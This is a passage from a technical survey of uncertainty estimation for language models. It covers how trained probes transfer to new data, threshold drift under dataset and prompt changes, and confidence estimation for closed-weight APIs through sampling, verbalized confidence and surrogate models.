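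LARS needs no access to the model's internals. In *Do Not Design, Learn*, Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues (2024) give a small language model, RoBERTa, the question and the answer, with each token followed by a code for its probability. To make the code, they divide the range from 0 to 1 into $k$ intervals and a vector into $k$ blocks, then fill the block that matches the probability's interval. With twelve positions and four intervals, a probability in the third interval fills positions 7 to 9. RoBERTa can then learn that a probability of 0.8 means different things for different words. This is useful because Llama 2 7B, for example, gave dates higher probabilities than people's names, although it was about equally accurate on both. On TriviaQA with Llama 3 8B, LARS had an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.748 for length-averaged likelihood. The main comparison leaves out MSP, which is usually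 the stronger likelihood baseline.

### ProbeDrift

Stacey and colleagues trained more than 2,000 probes to find out where such estimators stop working. Their framework, ProbeDrift, tests each estimator on six datasets after training it in five different ways, always with 1,800 examples. For a test on TriviaQA, the training sets are:

| Setting | Training data |
|---|---|
| Matched | 1,800 questions from TriviaQA |
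| Leave-one-out | 200 examples from each of nine other datasets, six of questions and three of summaries |
| One dataset, same task | 1,800 medical questions from MedQUAD |
| Several datasets, other task | 600 examples from each of three summarization datasets |
| One dataset, other task | 1,800 dialogue summaries from SamSum |

The next table gives the PRR on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the three short-answer datasets, TriviaQA, CoQA and SciQ (school science questions). AlignScore graded the answers. HUQ-SATMD is one of the hybrids with MSP.

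| Method | Matched | Leave-one-out | One, same task | Several, other task | One, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| SAPLMA, last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| UHead, one layer | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.27 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.13 | 0.19 |
| SATRMD | 0.47 | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| HUQ-SATMD | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
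| MSP | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

MSP needs no training, so its PRR is the same in every column. The best probe scores 0.06 higher than MSP on matched data but at least 0.22 lower in the last three settings. HUQ-SATMD is the only trained method that scores higher than MSP on new data, by 0.02 in the leave-one-out setting, but its PRR is negative when it is trained only on MedQUAD. On Gemma 2 9B, no trained method scores higher than MSP outside its training data, and the middle-layer version of SAPLMA scores lower than MSP even on matched data (0.58 against 0.64).

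Most of these figures come from a single training run. When Stacey and colleagues repeated some of the Llama tests five times, SAPLMA's average PRR after training on another task fell from 0.30 to 0.22. The last-layer version had a PRR of −0.33 on SciQ in the single run but averaged −0.02 over five runs. The drop on new data is therefore well supported, but individual negative values are unreliable.

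The settings also can't be ranked cleanly by how far they are from the test data. Middle-layer SAPLMA did worse after training on medical questions than after training on summaries, although the medical questions share a task with the test sets. The medical questions come from MedQUAD, which has long answers, while answers in the test sets are about two words long, so a change of answer format may do more harm than a change of task. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their settings mix differences in length, subject and difficulty.

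### Long answers

The long-answer half of ProbeDrift uses two news summarization datasets, XSum and CNN/DailyMail, and PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions. Its reference answers average 38 words. On Llama, middle-layer SAPLMA has a PRR of 0.32 on matched data and 0.03, 0.07, 0.12 and 0.04 in the other four settings.

MSP can't serve as a fallback for long answers, because its PRR is −0.01 on Llama and −0.10 on Gemma. None of the nine untrained methods, including those that compare samples, averages more than 0.10 on either model. Labelled answers from the target dataset therefore help more with long answers than with short ones, where MSP already achieves most of a matched probe's performance.

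Some of this failure may come from the grader. On PubMedQA, Llama sometimes replied with only "yes" or "no", and AlignScore gave those replies low scores. When GPT-5 labelled the training answers and also graded the test, SAPLMA's PRR on PubMedQA was 0.69 on matched data, 0.31 in the leave-one-out setting and 0.46 after training on summaries. With AlignScore grading the test instead, the same probe's PRR on matched data was −0.08, so the two graders differ in which long answers they rate as good. When one of the researchers checked 50 pairs of XSum summaries, GPT-5's choices matched the human ones better than AlignScore's did, but the error margins overlapped widely.

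### Why probes fail on new data

An estimator could fail on new questions because the model's activations do not encode correctness on them, or because they encode it differently than on the training data. Stacey and colleagues tested this by compressing each hidden state to two numbers chosen to predict AlignScore on the training data. On TriviaQA, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual grades was 0.54 with matched training data, but fell to 0.26 in the leave-one-out setting and 0.27 after training on summaries. On PubMedQA, it fell from 0.35 to slightly below zero.

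Linear probes still worked when Stacey and colleagues trained and tested them within each dataset, so the activations contained the relevant information but encoded it differently across datasets. For example, correct trivia answers might raise one activation and good summaries another. A probe trained on summaries would then rely on the second activation, which may reflect only sentence length when the model answers trivia. Training on more summaries would not correct this. Quadrupling the training data raised the PRR on tasks not used for training only from 0.30 to 0.32.

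### Design choices that help

The choice of layer matters more than the choice of method. With matched training data, middle-layer probes score 0.58 and last-layer probes score 0.52, averaged over Llama and Gemma on SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA. After training on summaries, the scores fall to 0.25 and −0.05, respectively. Middle layers were also more robust on four other models, except Qwen2.5 3B, where somewhat later layers did better.

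Averaging the hidden states over the whole answer also helps probes transfer to other tasks. Across six models, probes using the average and probes using only the final token both had a leave-one-out PRR of 0.27. After training on another task, the averaged version scored 0.20 and the final-token version 0.08. A developer who tests only on matched data would hardly notice the effect of either choice.

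Training labels have a smaller effect on short answers. Training on GPT-5's labels instead of AlignScore's raised the leave-one-out PRR on SciQ and TriviaQA from 0.52 to 0.56, even though the test answers were still graded with AlignScore. UHead's more elaborate transformer was slightly less robust than SAPLMA's plain network when both were given the same middle-layer hidden states.

### Hybrid Back-Off

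If a probe is useful near its training data and MSP is useful everywhere, a system can shift from one to the other. Hybrid Back-Off, which Stacey and colleagues designed for short answers, first ranks the new answer's Mahalanobis distance among those of the training examples. Dividing the rank by the number of examples plus one gives $R$, which is near 0 for a typical answer and near 1 for an unusual one. The score is

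$$U=(1-w)\,U_{\text{probe}}+w\,U_{\text{MSP}},\qquad w=\min(1,\,R+0.5),$$

where both uncertainty scores are ranks scaled from 0 to 1.

For example, an answer that ranks 360th by distance among 1,800 training examples has an $R$ of 0.20, so MSP gets a weight of 0.70. If the probe scores the answer 0.9 and MSP scores it 0.4, the combined score is $0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.4=0.55$. Any answer in the more distant half is scored by MSP alone. Even if test distances were distributed like the training distances, MSP's weight would average 7/8.

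On Llama's short answers, Hybrid Back-Off has a PRR of 0.66 on matched data and 0.61 in the leave-one-out setting, compared with 0.57 for MSP. In the three harder settings it also scores 0.57, because it falls back to MSP. On Gemma it beats MSP on matched data (0.67 against 0.64) but scores lower in the leave-one-out setting (0.61 against 0.64). The method mostly prevents losses relative to MSP, and its gains occur when the test data is close to the training data.

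Earlier hybrids did the opposite. HUQ, for example, uses MSP for familiar answers and brings in the trained score for unusual ones, where ProbeDrift found trained scores least reliable.

Backing off to MSP worsens results on long answers; on Gemma, it lowers the matched PRR from 0.32 for the probe alone to 0.03. The method also ranks each score within the whole test set, so a live system would need a stored set of earlier answers to rank against.

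### A test of 19 features

In a June 2026 study, Srey and colleagues trained linear probes, varying the input across 19 features from five models. Their seven datasets use short factual, yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers. The table shows AUROC for some of the features. The first column averages all five models, and the other two cover only Qwen3 8B.

| Feature | Same dataset | New dataset, same format | New format |
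|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| SATMD distances | 0.648 | 0.561 | 0.458 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |

Hidden-state and attention features carry over well between datasets with the same format, such as from TriviaQA to SciQ. This change is much milder than the one in ProbeDrift's "same task" setting, from long medical answers to two-word ones. Both studies found that probes on raw activations do badly when the format changes.

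Internal variance performs almost as well outside its training data as on it. It consists of token entropy and two measures of how much the hidden state changes from layer to layer. One of these, circular variance, is computed by scaling each layer's hidden state to length 1, averaging the results, and subtracting the length of the average from 1. It is 0 if all the hidden states point in the same direction, and $1-\sqrt{2}/2\approx0.29$ for two hidden states at right angles.

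Its stability may be partly due to chance. The other measure, based on the covariance between layers, had an AUROC of 0.529 on its own in the first column and 0.717 in the second. Training on the wrong dataset can't really improve a feature, because a linear probe on a single number does little except decide whether high values mean risk. Srey and colleagues found that probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same answers in nearly opposite orders. The ranking of features also changed substantially on Gemma 3 12B.

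In this study's tests, a trained probe takes as input a feature called MSP, which is the average probability of the most likely token at each position. The study doesn't test the MSP method itself, so the feature's low scores are not evidence against the untrained sequence probability in ProbeDrift.

A second experiment does compare trained and untrained scores on new data. Srey and colleagues trained probes on the seven datasets and applied them to single claims in long texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. They trained a second group of probes on 256 claims from biographies. The table gives AUROC averaged over eight sets of texts that neither group had trained on, with standard errors of about 0.01.

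| Score | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden state, trained on seven datasets | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Last hidden state, trained on biographies | 0.620 | 0.594 | 0.562 |
| Internal variance, trained on seven datasets | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Token entropy, untrained | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Semantic entropy, untrained, five samples | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |

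Srey and colleagues conclude that the pretrained probes are a practical starting point when no labels are available. But internal variance includes token entropy and does no better here than token entropy alone, which needs no training. All the scores are modest, and GPT-5.4 Mini graded most of these claims without reference texts, so some of the labels are probably wrong.

### Studies that found good transfer

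No two of the papers that Stacey and colleagues surveyed used the same combination of datasets to test transfer. Of those that tested it, 46% did not include a strong untrained baseline such as MSP, and 61% did not include a probe on a middle layer. Three papers from 2025 report clear success at transfer. Their test settings explain much of that success, but not all of it.

Shelmanov and colleagues trained UHead on biographies and tested it on texts about seven other subjects. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for Mistral 7B. Flagging claims at random would give an area equal to the share of claims that are false.

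| Method | Biographies | Cities | Movies | Books | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Claim probability | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| CCP | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| UHead | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

With Gemma 2 9B, UHead also beat the untrained scores on biographies in Russian, Chinese and German after training only in English. These are large gains over a strong baseline. But in every test, the model writes an encyclopedic text about a famous subject, the text is split into claims in the same way, and GPT-4o labels the claims. The tests vary the subject or the language but keep the format fixed, a kind of change that Srey and colleagues also found mild for short answers.

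Format alone can't explain this, because Srey and colleagues used the same subjects and their biography-trained probes did no better than token entropy. They had 256 labelled claims, whereas Shelmanov and colleagues had up to 3,300 biography prompts, or nearly 80,000 claims if each text contained about 24, as in their speed test. A few hundred labels may be enough when the training and test data match, but transfer across subjects seems to need far more. ProbeDrift, which reported a poor result for UHead, used 1,800 examples and scored whole answers instead of claims, so it is not a direct replication either.

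Vazhentsev and colleagues ran a leave-one-out test, the mildest change in ProbeDrift, on Llama 3.1 8B. Their hybrid HUQ-SATRMD had the best mean rank, 1.71 against 2.29 for MSP. Averaged over the seven results in their table, its PRR was 0.43 and MSP's was 0.37. Most of that lead comes from MMLU, where the hybrid scored 0.77 and MSP 0.41, and without MMLU the averages differ by less than 0.01.

Their baseline probe, SAPLMA, was also much weaker than ProbeDrift's. In the leave-one-out test on SciQ, it had a PRR of 0.09 in their study and 0.57 in ProbeDrift, although both used the same language model and graded answers with AlignScore. A gap that large must come mostly from differences in how the two groups built and trained the probe. The weak baseline made the density features look more robust by comparison than they were.

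In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token while the model writes, so that a system can flag an invented name or citation immediately. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the training texts using web search, and a person agreed with it on 84% of 50 sampled labels. On long texts by Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for an adapted form of semantic entropy. Training a small adapter inside the language model together with the probe raised this to 0.90. The probes also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, which were not in their training data. Probes trained on long texts did well on short questions, but probes trained on short questions did worse on long texts than those trained on long texts.

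Stacey and colleagues ran the published probes for Llama 3.1 8B on their own datasets. The probes' PRR averaged 0.38 on short answers, below MSP's 0.57, and −0.02 on long ones. It was only 0.37 on TriviaQA, which was part of the probes' training data. However, this retest treated each answer as a single entity and graded it as a whole. A summary can be poor without containing an invented name, so a probe can detect invented names well in long texts and still be useless for ranking summaries.

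## Thresholds on new data and altered prompts

AUROC and PRR summarize how well an uncertainty score ranks answers across all possible cut-offs, but a working system uses only one. Someone has to choose the score above which the system withholds an answer or sends it to a person, usually using graded answers to questions that differ from those users will ask. Trained probes often rank answers badly on new data. A score that still ranks answers well can also fail there if all its values have shifted, because the old cut-off is then in the wrong place.

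Treating the score as a probability does not solve this problem. In *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of hallucination detectors, the detector with the second-highest AUROC gave most answers a score between 0.05 and 0.20, yet 39% to 69% of the answers in that range contained hallucinations. A cut-off of 0.5 would have missed all of these hallucinations. The best-calibrated detector ranked only fourth of six by AUROC.

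### Average recall error

Bakman and colleagues measured how well cut-offs chosen on one set of questions work on another. They chose the cut-off that gave a target recall (the share of wrong answers that the system flags) on one set of graded answers, applied it to a second set, and compared the recall there with the target.

Suppose the first set contains five wrong answers, with uncertainty scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. A cut-off of 0.55 flags four of them, for a recall of 80%. On the new questions, every score is 0.1 lower, for right and wrong answers alike. The wrong answers now score 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, so the same cut-off flags only three. Recall falls to 60%, an error of 0.20, although the AUROC is unchanged.

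Average recall error, ARE, is the mean of these gaps over a set $R$ of targets, which runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001:

$$\text{ARE}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r^*\in R}|r^*-r|.$$

Here $r^*$ is the target and $r$ is the recall on the second set. For example, ARE would be 0.17 if the recall were always the square of the target, so that a target of 80% gave 64% and a target of 50% gave 25%. The measure doesn't show whether a cut-off flags too few wrong answers or too many. It also doesn't count right answers that the system flags by mistake, so a low ARE doesn't mean a cut-off is useful.

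### Cut-offs from trivia, search questions and arithmetic

Each run used 500 graded answers to set the cut-offs and 1,000 to test them, and the results are averages of five runs. The table gives the ARE on TriviaQA when the cut-offs came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions (NQ) or GSM8K. MARS is a likelihood score that gives more weight to the tokens that answer the question.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: TriviaQA | NQ | GSM8K | GPT-4o-mini: TriviaQA | NQ | GSM8K |
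|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.040 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.060 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| Eccentricity | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 | 0.057 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| Length-averaged likelihood | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.055 | 0.035 | 0.049 |
| Degree matrix | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.169 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.142 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 | 0.123 | 0.163 | 0.200 |
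| Verbalized confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 | 0.084 | 0.131 | 0.142 |
| LARS (trained) | 0.035 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.289 |

With cut-offs from TriviaQA, most methods have an ARE below 0.05 on Llama, and much of that is probably noise. If 30% of the answers were wrong, 500 questions would give about 150 errors for placing the cut-off, and chance alone would produce an ARE of about 0.03. Noise may also explain why cut-offs from NQ often did slightly better than cut-offs from TriviaQA on GPT-4o-mini. If the model makes more mistakes on NQ, the cut-off is based on more errors and is therefore less noisy.

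In LM-Polygraph, the degree-matrix score ranked trivia answers better than semantic entropy did. Its cut-offs transfer well from NQ but poorly from GSM8K, with an ARE of 0.169 on Llama, compared with 0.073 for semantic entropy. Eccentricity uses the same kind of similarity matrix but has an ARE of only 0.069, so how a method summarizes the matrix also matters. Only MARS, semantic entropy and eccentricity stay below 0.10 throughout the table. They also stayed below 0.10 in the reverse test, which applied cut-offs from TriviaQA to GSM8K.

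LARS has the largest error in the table, 0.289 on GPT-4o-mini, and its error reached 0.395 in the reverse test. Its training data included thousands of questions from each of the three datasets, so unfamiliar questions can't be the cause of the error. It may have learned a different range of scores for each kind of question, which would not harm its ranking within one dataset.

Bakman and colleagues conclude that the data used to set a threshold should resemble the questions the system will receive. They tested only two models, so the methods may well rank differently on others.

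### Why cut-offs move

One cause is answer length. An attention-based score, defined in the study as a sum over all tokens, had an ARE of 0.027 on Llama with cut-offs from either TriviaQA or NQ, and 0.261 with cut-offs from GSM8K.

The study leaves out MSP, but MSP's formula implies the same problem. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a four-token trivia answer has an uncertainty of 0.04, while a worked solution of 129 tokens, the GSM8K average, has an uncertainty of 0.73. A cut-off of 0.5 would pass the first and flag the second. MSP's strong ranking on short answers is therefore no reason to reuse its cut-offs on longer ones. Averaging over tokens removes this effect, but length-averaged likelihood still had an ARE of 0.103 on Llama, so length isn't the only cause.

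Recall, the share of errors caught, can change even if every score is the true probability of an error. If 100 answers have a 50% risk of being wrong and another 100 have a 10% risk, there are 60 errors on average, and a cut-off at 30% risk catches 50 of them, or 83%. If instead 20 answers have the 50% risk and 180 have the 10% risk, there are 28 errors on average, and the same cut-off catches 10, or 36%. A system that must catch a fixed share of errors therefore needs a new cut-off when the mix of easy and hard questions changes. One that withholds any answer with more than a 30% risk can keep the old cut-off, provided the score stays calibrated.

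*SHIFT-JEV* (October 2026), a study of models that make decisions and may abstain, recommends setting one cut-off on familiar data and another on a stand-in for the new data, then using the stricter of the two. This rule broke the limit on errors least often in the study's experiments, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards and want it confirmed on other kinds of change. They also recommend reporting the share of questions answered alongside the number of violations, because a system can avoid violations by never answering.

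### Converting scores to confidence

Vashurin and colleagues tested four ways of converting a raw score to a confidence between 0 and 1. Linear scaling bases the confidence on where the score falls between the lowest and highest scores in a calibration set. Quantile scaling uses the share of calibration answers that had a higher uncertainty score. Neither method uses the quality of the calibration answers, so a confidence of 0.8 from quantile scaling means only that 80% of those answers were scored as more uncertain.

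Binning and isotonic regression do use the quality grades. Suppose three equally large bins, in order of rising uncertainty, have average qualities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6. Binning gives each answer the average of its bin, so it ranks the most uncertain answers above the middle group. Isotonic regression doesn't let estimated quality rise with uncertainty, so it merges the last two bins at 0.55. The version in LM-Polygraph then draws sloping lines between the levels so that answers keep their original order.

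The evidence that fitted conversions are better calibrated comes from the mean squared difference between confidence and AlignScore. But the researchers fitted the conversions on the benchmark's combined training sets and tested them on the combined test sets from the same datasets. The result doesn't show whether a confidence of 0.8 would still correspond to an average AlignScore of about 0.8 on a dataset outside the benchmark or with a different prompt.

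Even within the collection, pooling tasks can hide errors. If translations with an average quality of 0.85 and an equal number of summaries with an average quality of 0.05 had the same raw score, the fitted confidence would be 0.45, which matches the average of the pool but is 0.40 too low for the translations and 0.40 too high for the summaries.

Converting raw uncertainty scores to confidences also cannot fix a misplaced cut-off. If confidence always falls as the raw score rises, withholding answers below a confidence of 0.7 is equivalent to withholding answers above some raw score, and it has the same recall error on new data. Correcting the cut-off requires graded answers from the new setting.

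### Typos and chat history

Prompts for the same task also vary in use. Bakman and colleagues added typos to questions from TriviaQA and GSM8K by randomly replacing, swapping, deleting or inserting a character. Most methods kept their PRR, even with two typos in a question. Putting three earlier questions and answers before the new one, whether or not they were of the same type, also did little harm except to the attention-based score. On GPT-4o-mini, earlier arithmetic problems improved some likelihood scores on GSM8K, perhaps because they served as worked examples. However, prompts that urge a model to sound confident weaken some scores, especially those based on token probabilities. Scores that compare several outputs are less affected.

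These tests measured only how well the scores rank answers. A typo or an earlier exchange could raise or lower every score without changing the PRR, and a fixed cut-off would then flag a different share of answers.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, found such shifts when the earlier conversation is relevant to the question. In their tests, the model received clues to a city, an object or a quiz answer one at a time and guessed after each clue. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 and compared average confidence with accuracy at each stage of the conversation. For verbalized confidence and P(True), the gap was typically 40 to 80 percentage points. The share of repeated samples that matched the guess was usually the best-calibrated score on the quiz questions, but in the city game its gap ranged from 38 to 69 points.

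Some of the confidence came from the length of the conversation alone. In the city game, a new clue raised the average P(True) of Llama 3.1 8B from 74% to 83%. Replacing the clue with an empty exchange that only confirmed it was a valid hint raised the average to 85%. In the object game, empty exchanges tended to lower P(True), so the effect depends on the format.

Zhang and colleagues also proposed a score based on whether the model judges the clues sufficient to single out its answer. This score tracked the clues more closely than P(True) did, but it depended heavily on how they were presented. On Qwen2.5 7B, the average score in the object game fell from 63% to 13% when a short summary of the same clues replaced the conversation. A cut-off at 50% would therefore accept a typical guess based on the conversation but reject one based on the summary. Averaged across models, accuracy barely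 differed between the two formats.

*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) reports that persuasion by the user can worsen calibration over a conversation.

### Paraphrase and translation

In *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, an early test of paraphrasing, Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) used eight open models from the Falcon and Mistral families, all now old. They generated about eight paraphrases of each item in a set of true and false statements built from Wikipedia facts and a set of short questions. Every method's area under the precision-recall curve stayed much the same across the paraphrases.

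Scores for single facts were far less steady. They checked this with trained probes, the best method in their comparison. The probes gave many facts nearly the same score in every wording, but for many others the standard deviation across wordings was as high as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some wordings of a fact scored near the bottom and others near the top. The overall figure can still stay steady because rewording can change which facts the probe gets wrong without changing how many. A developer who looks only at that figure would miss this, but whether a user's answer is accepted or withheld could depend on how the question was worded.

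Translation gave similar results. Probes trained on English statements scored 0.73 to 0.91 on French translations and 0.61 to 0.91 on Polish ones, where chance is 0.5. On models with 40 billion or more parameters, the scores that probes gave the same facts in different languages correlated at above 0.7. But the distributions of these scores differed statistically significantly between languages on every model, so a cut-off chosen for English may not suit French. With thousands of statements, even a small difference is statistically significant, and the test doesn't show how far a cut-off would have to move.

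In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, the January 2026 study of language variation, Xia and colleagues kept the question fixed and reworded only the instruction around it, in ten ways. Robustness is one minus the average standard deviation of confidence across wordings that led to the same answer. Stability is the same calculation over differently worded samples of one answer. Sensitivity measures how much more the confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. The table gives averages over eleven models on SciQ.

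| Method | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Sequence likelihood, Platt-scaled | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| P(True) | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| SAPLMA probe | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| P(IK) probe | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

A score that hardly varies can easily have high robustness. Platt scaling raises the robustness of sequence likelihood from 0.94 to 0.99 and cuts its sensitivity from 0.17 to 0.04 because it squeezes the scores into a narrower range. It does not change the ranking of answers, so a cut-off moved to the matching point on the new scale would flag the same answers as before.

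A robustness of 0.94 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.06 in confidence between wordings, which can also be enough to move borderline answers across the cut-off. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, an answer whose average confidence is 0.05 below the cut-off would pass under about one wording in five. The measure also excludes every wording that changed the answer itself, the change a user would notice most.

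The low sensitivity of most methods is a weakness that calibration and AUROC can miss. Xia and colleagues simulated questions whose chance of a correct answer, $p$, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a score that reports $p$ for every answer to a question, right or wrong. Its calibration is almost perfect, and its AUROC is

$$\int_0^1 2p\,(2p-p^2)\,dp=\tfrac{4}{3}-\tfrac{1}{2}=0.83,$$

where $2p$ is the density of $p$ among right answers and $2p-p^2$ is the share of wrong answers with a lower value. P(IK) works in this way, since it reads only the question. It can help decide which questions to withhold, but it can't choose between two answers to the same question, or react when a reworded prompt turns a right answer into a wrong one.

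The study covers only English questions. It leaves out sampling-based methods because its own measures already require several answers, so it is still unknown whether the fairly steady thresholds of semantic entropy would hold if the instructions changed.

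## Estimating uncertainty for closed-weight models

Companies that sell access to a model through an API keep its hidden states private, which rules out probes and density methods. Many also withhold the token probabilities needed to compute MSP, perplexity and CCP. Whether a developer can get these probabilities depends on the company, the model version and sometimes a setting.

### What the interfaces return

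Google added token probabilities to its Vertex AI service in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users later reported that requests for these probabilities from preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1 had worked until the day of the report, then failed with an error that the model did not support the feature. Another user, J_Kvt, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that neither model returned probabilities, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did.

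OpenAI's models don't return token probabilities for answers they reason about first. According to a user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, this has been true since o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users got probabilities from GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off but had trouble with GPT-5.4-mini. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who wanted probabilities as a confidence signal for classification found that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 returned an empty list whenever the request required the answer in a fixed data format.

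These are individual users' reports and don't cover the newest models, so it is worth sending a test request before choosing a method. Turning reasoning off to get probabilities also means scoring a different, probably less accurate answer. Without token probabilities, a developer can sample the model repeatedly, ask it how sure it is, or use a surrogate model.

### Sampling or asking

Vashurin and colleagues used LM-Polygraph to compare the first two options on GPT-4o-mini, using only the model's text. The table gives the PRR of some of the methods they tested.

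| Method | CoQA | TriviaQA | MMLU | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eccentricity | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Share of samples with the most common wording | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| P(True), from repeated replies | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Confidence phrase, same turn | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
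| Confidence number, same turn | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Confidence number, second turn | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Reasoning first, number in second turn | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Asking for the number in a second turn raised the mean PRR from 0.33 to 0.39. Accuracy differed by at most one point between the two prompts, so the gain doesn't come from better answers. A second turn also costs the developer much less than a set of samples. Sampling still did better on the two datasets with free-form answers. Semantic entropy did no better than counting identical strings, probably because the answers are short.

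A developer with graded answers can train a confidence estimator on the text alone. In *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024) sampled each model on the original prompt and on four altered versions, made by translating the prompt into French and back, reordering sentences, repeating sentences, or removing common words such as "the". For each version, they counted the distinct meanings among the answers and measured the answers' word overlap. A logistic regression trained on 1,000 graded examples from the same dataset estimated confidence from these features. For longer answers, another feature measured whether one part of the answer contradicted the rest.

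On GPT-4, the regression had AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.96 on four question-answering datasets. The best alternative on all four was GPT-4's own stated confidence, averaged over five replies, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. The regression used five generations for each version of the prompt. With three, its AUROC on TriviaQA fell to 0.93, just below the 0.94 for averaged stated confidence. Its labels came from a word-overlap grader with a cut-off of 0.3, so some of its advantage may come from learning which answers that grader accepts.

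The regression transferred well between models. When Pedapati and colleagues trained it on answers from Llama 2 13B and applied it to GPT-4, AUROC was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower than when they trained it on GPT-4's own answers. The largest drop for any pair of models on question answering was 0.08, when they trained it on Llama's answers and applied it to Flan-UL2 on CoQA. But every transfer test used the same dataset for training and testing, and trained estimators often fail when the dataset changes. A developer could use an open model to collect the training data, but would still have to sample the closed model many times for each new question.

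### How a surrogate works

A surrogate replaces those extra samples with a pass through an open model:

1. The developer sends the question to the closed model, called the target, and keeps its answer.
2. The developer gives the same question to an open model, the surrogate, and reads the surrogate's token probabilities.
3. The confidence is either the probability of the surrogate's own best answer or the probability the surrogate gives to the target's answer.
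4. One minus that confidence is the uncertainty score for the target's answer.

The choice in the third step can change the result substantially. Suppose the target answers B to a multiple-choice question, and the surrogate gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.75 and 0.05. The confidence is 0.75 if we use the surrogate's top answer, C, but 0.15 if we use the target's answer. The first score measures how easy the question is for the surrogate, while the second also measures whether the surrogate agrees with the target.

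Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, introduced the idea using the first version. They tested it on 12 multiple-choice datasets: TruthfulQA, CommonsenseQA, OpenbookQA, MedQA (medical exam questions), and eight MMLU subjects. The main targets were GPT-4 and Claude-v1.3, neither of which returned token probabilities at the time, and the main surrogate was the Llama 2 70B base model.

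### GPT-4 with Llama 2 as surrogate

The study's main measure, labeled AUC, is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. This is the average accuracy as the system answers a growing share of the questions, starting with those it is most confident about. Answering in random order gives an AUC equal to overall accuracy, which was 73.5% for GPT-4. A perfect order would have given about 94.8%, calculated from GPT-4's accuracy on each dataset. The table therefore adds a rescaled column, where 0 is random order and 1 is perfect order.

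| Confidence in GPT-4's answers | AUC | Rescaled | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by GPT-4 | 80.5% | 0.33 | 0.650 | 0.164 |
| Surrogate | 82.1% | 0.40 | 0.657 | 0.242 |
| Mixture of the two | 83.4% | 0.46 | 0.699 | 0.123 |
| Stated, combined over five samples | 82.8% | 0.44 | 0.719 | 0.187 |
| Mixture using the five samples | 84.6% | 0.52 | 0.741 | 0.164 |

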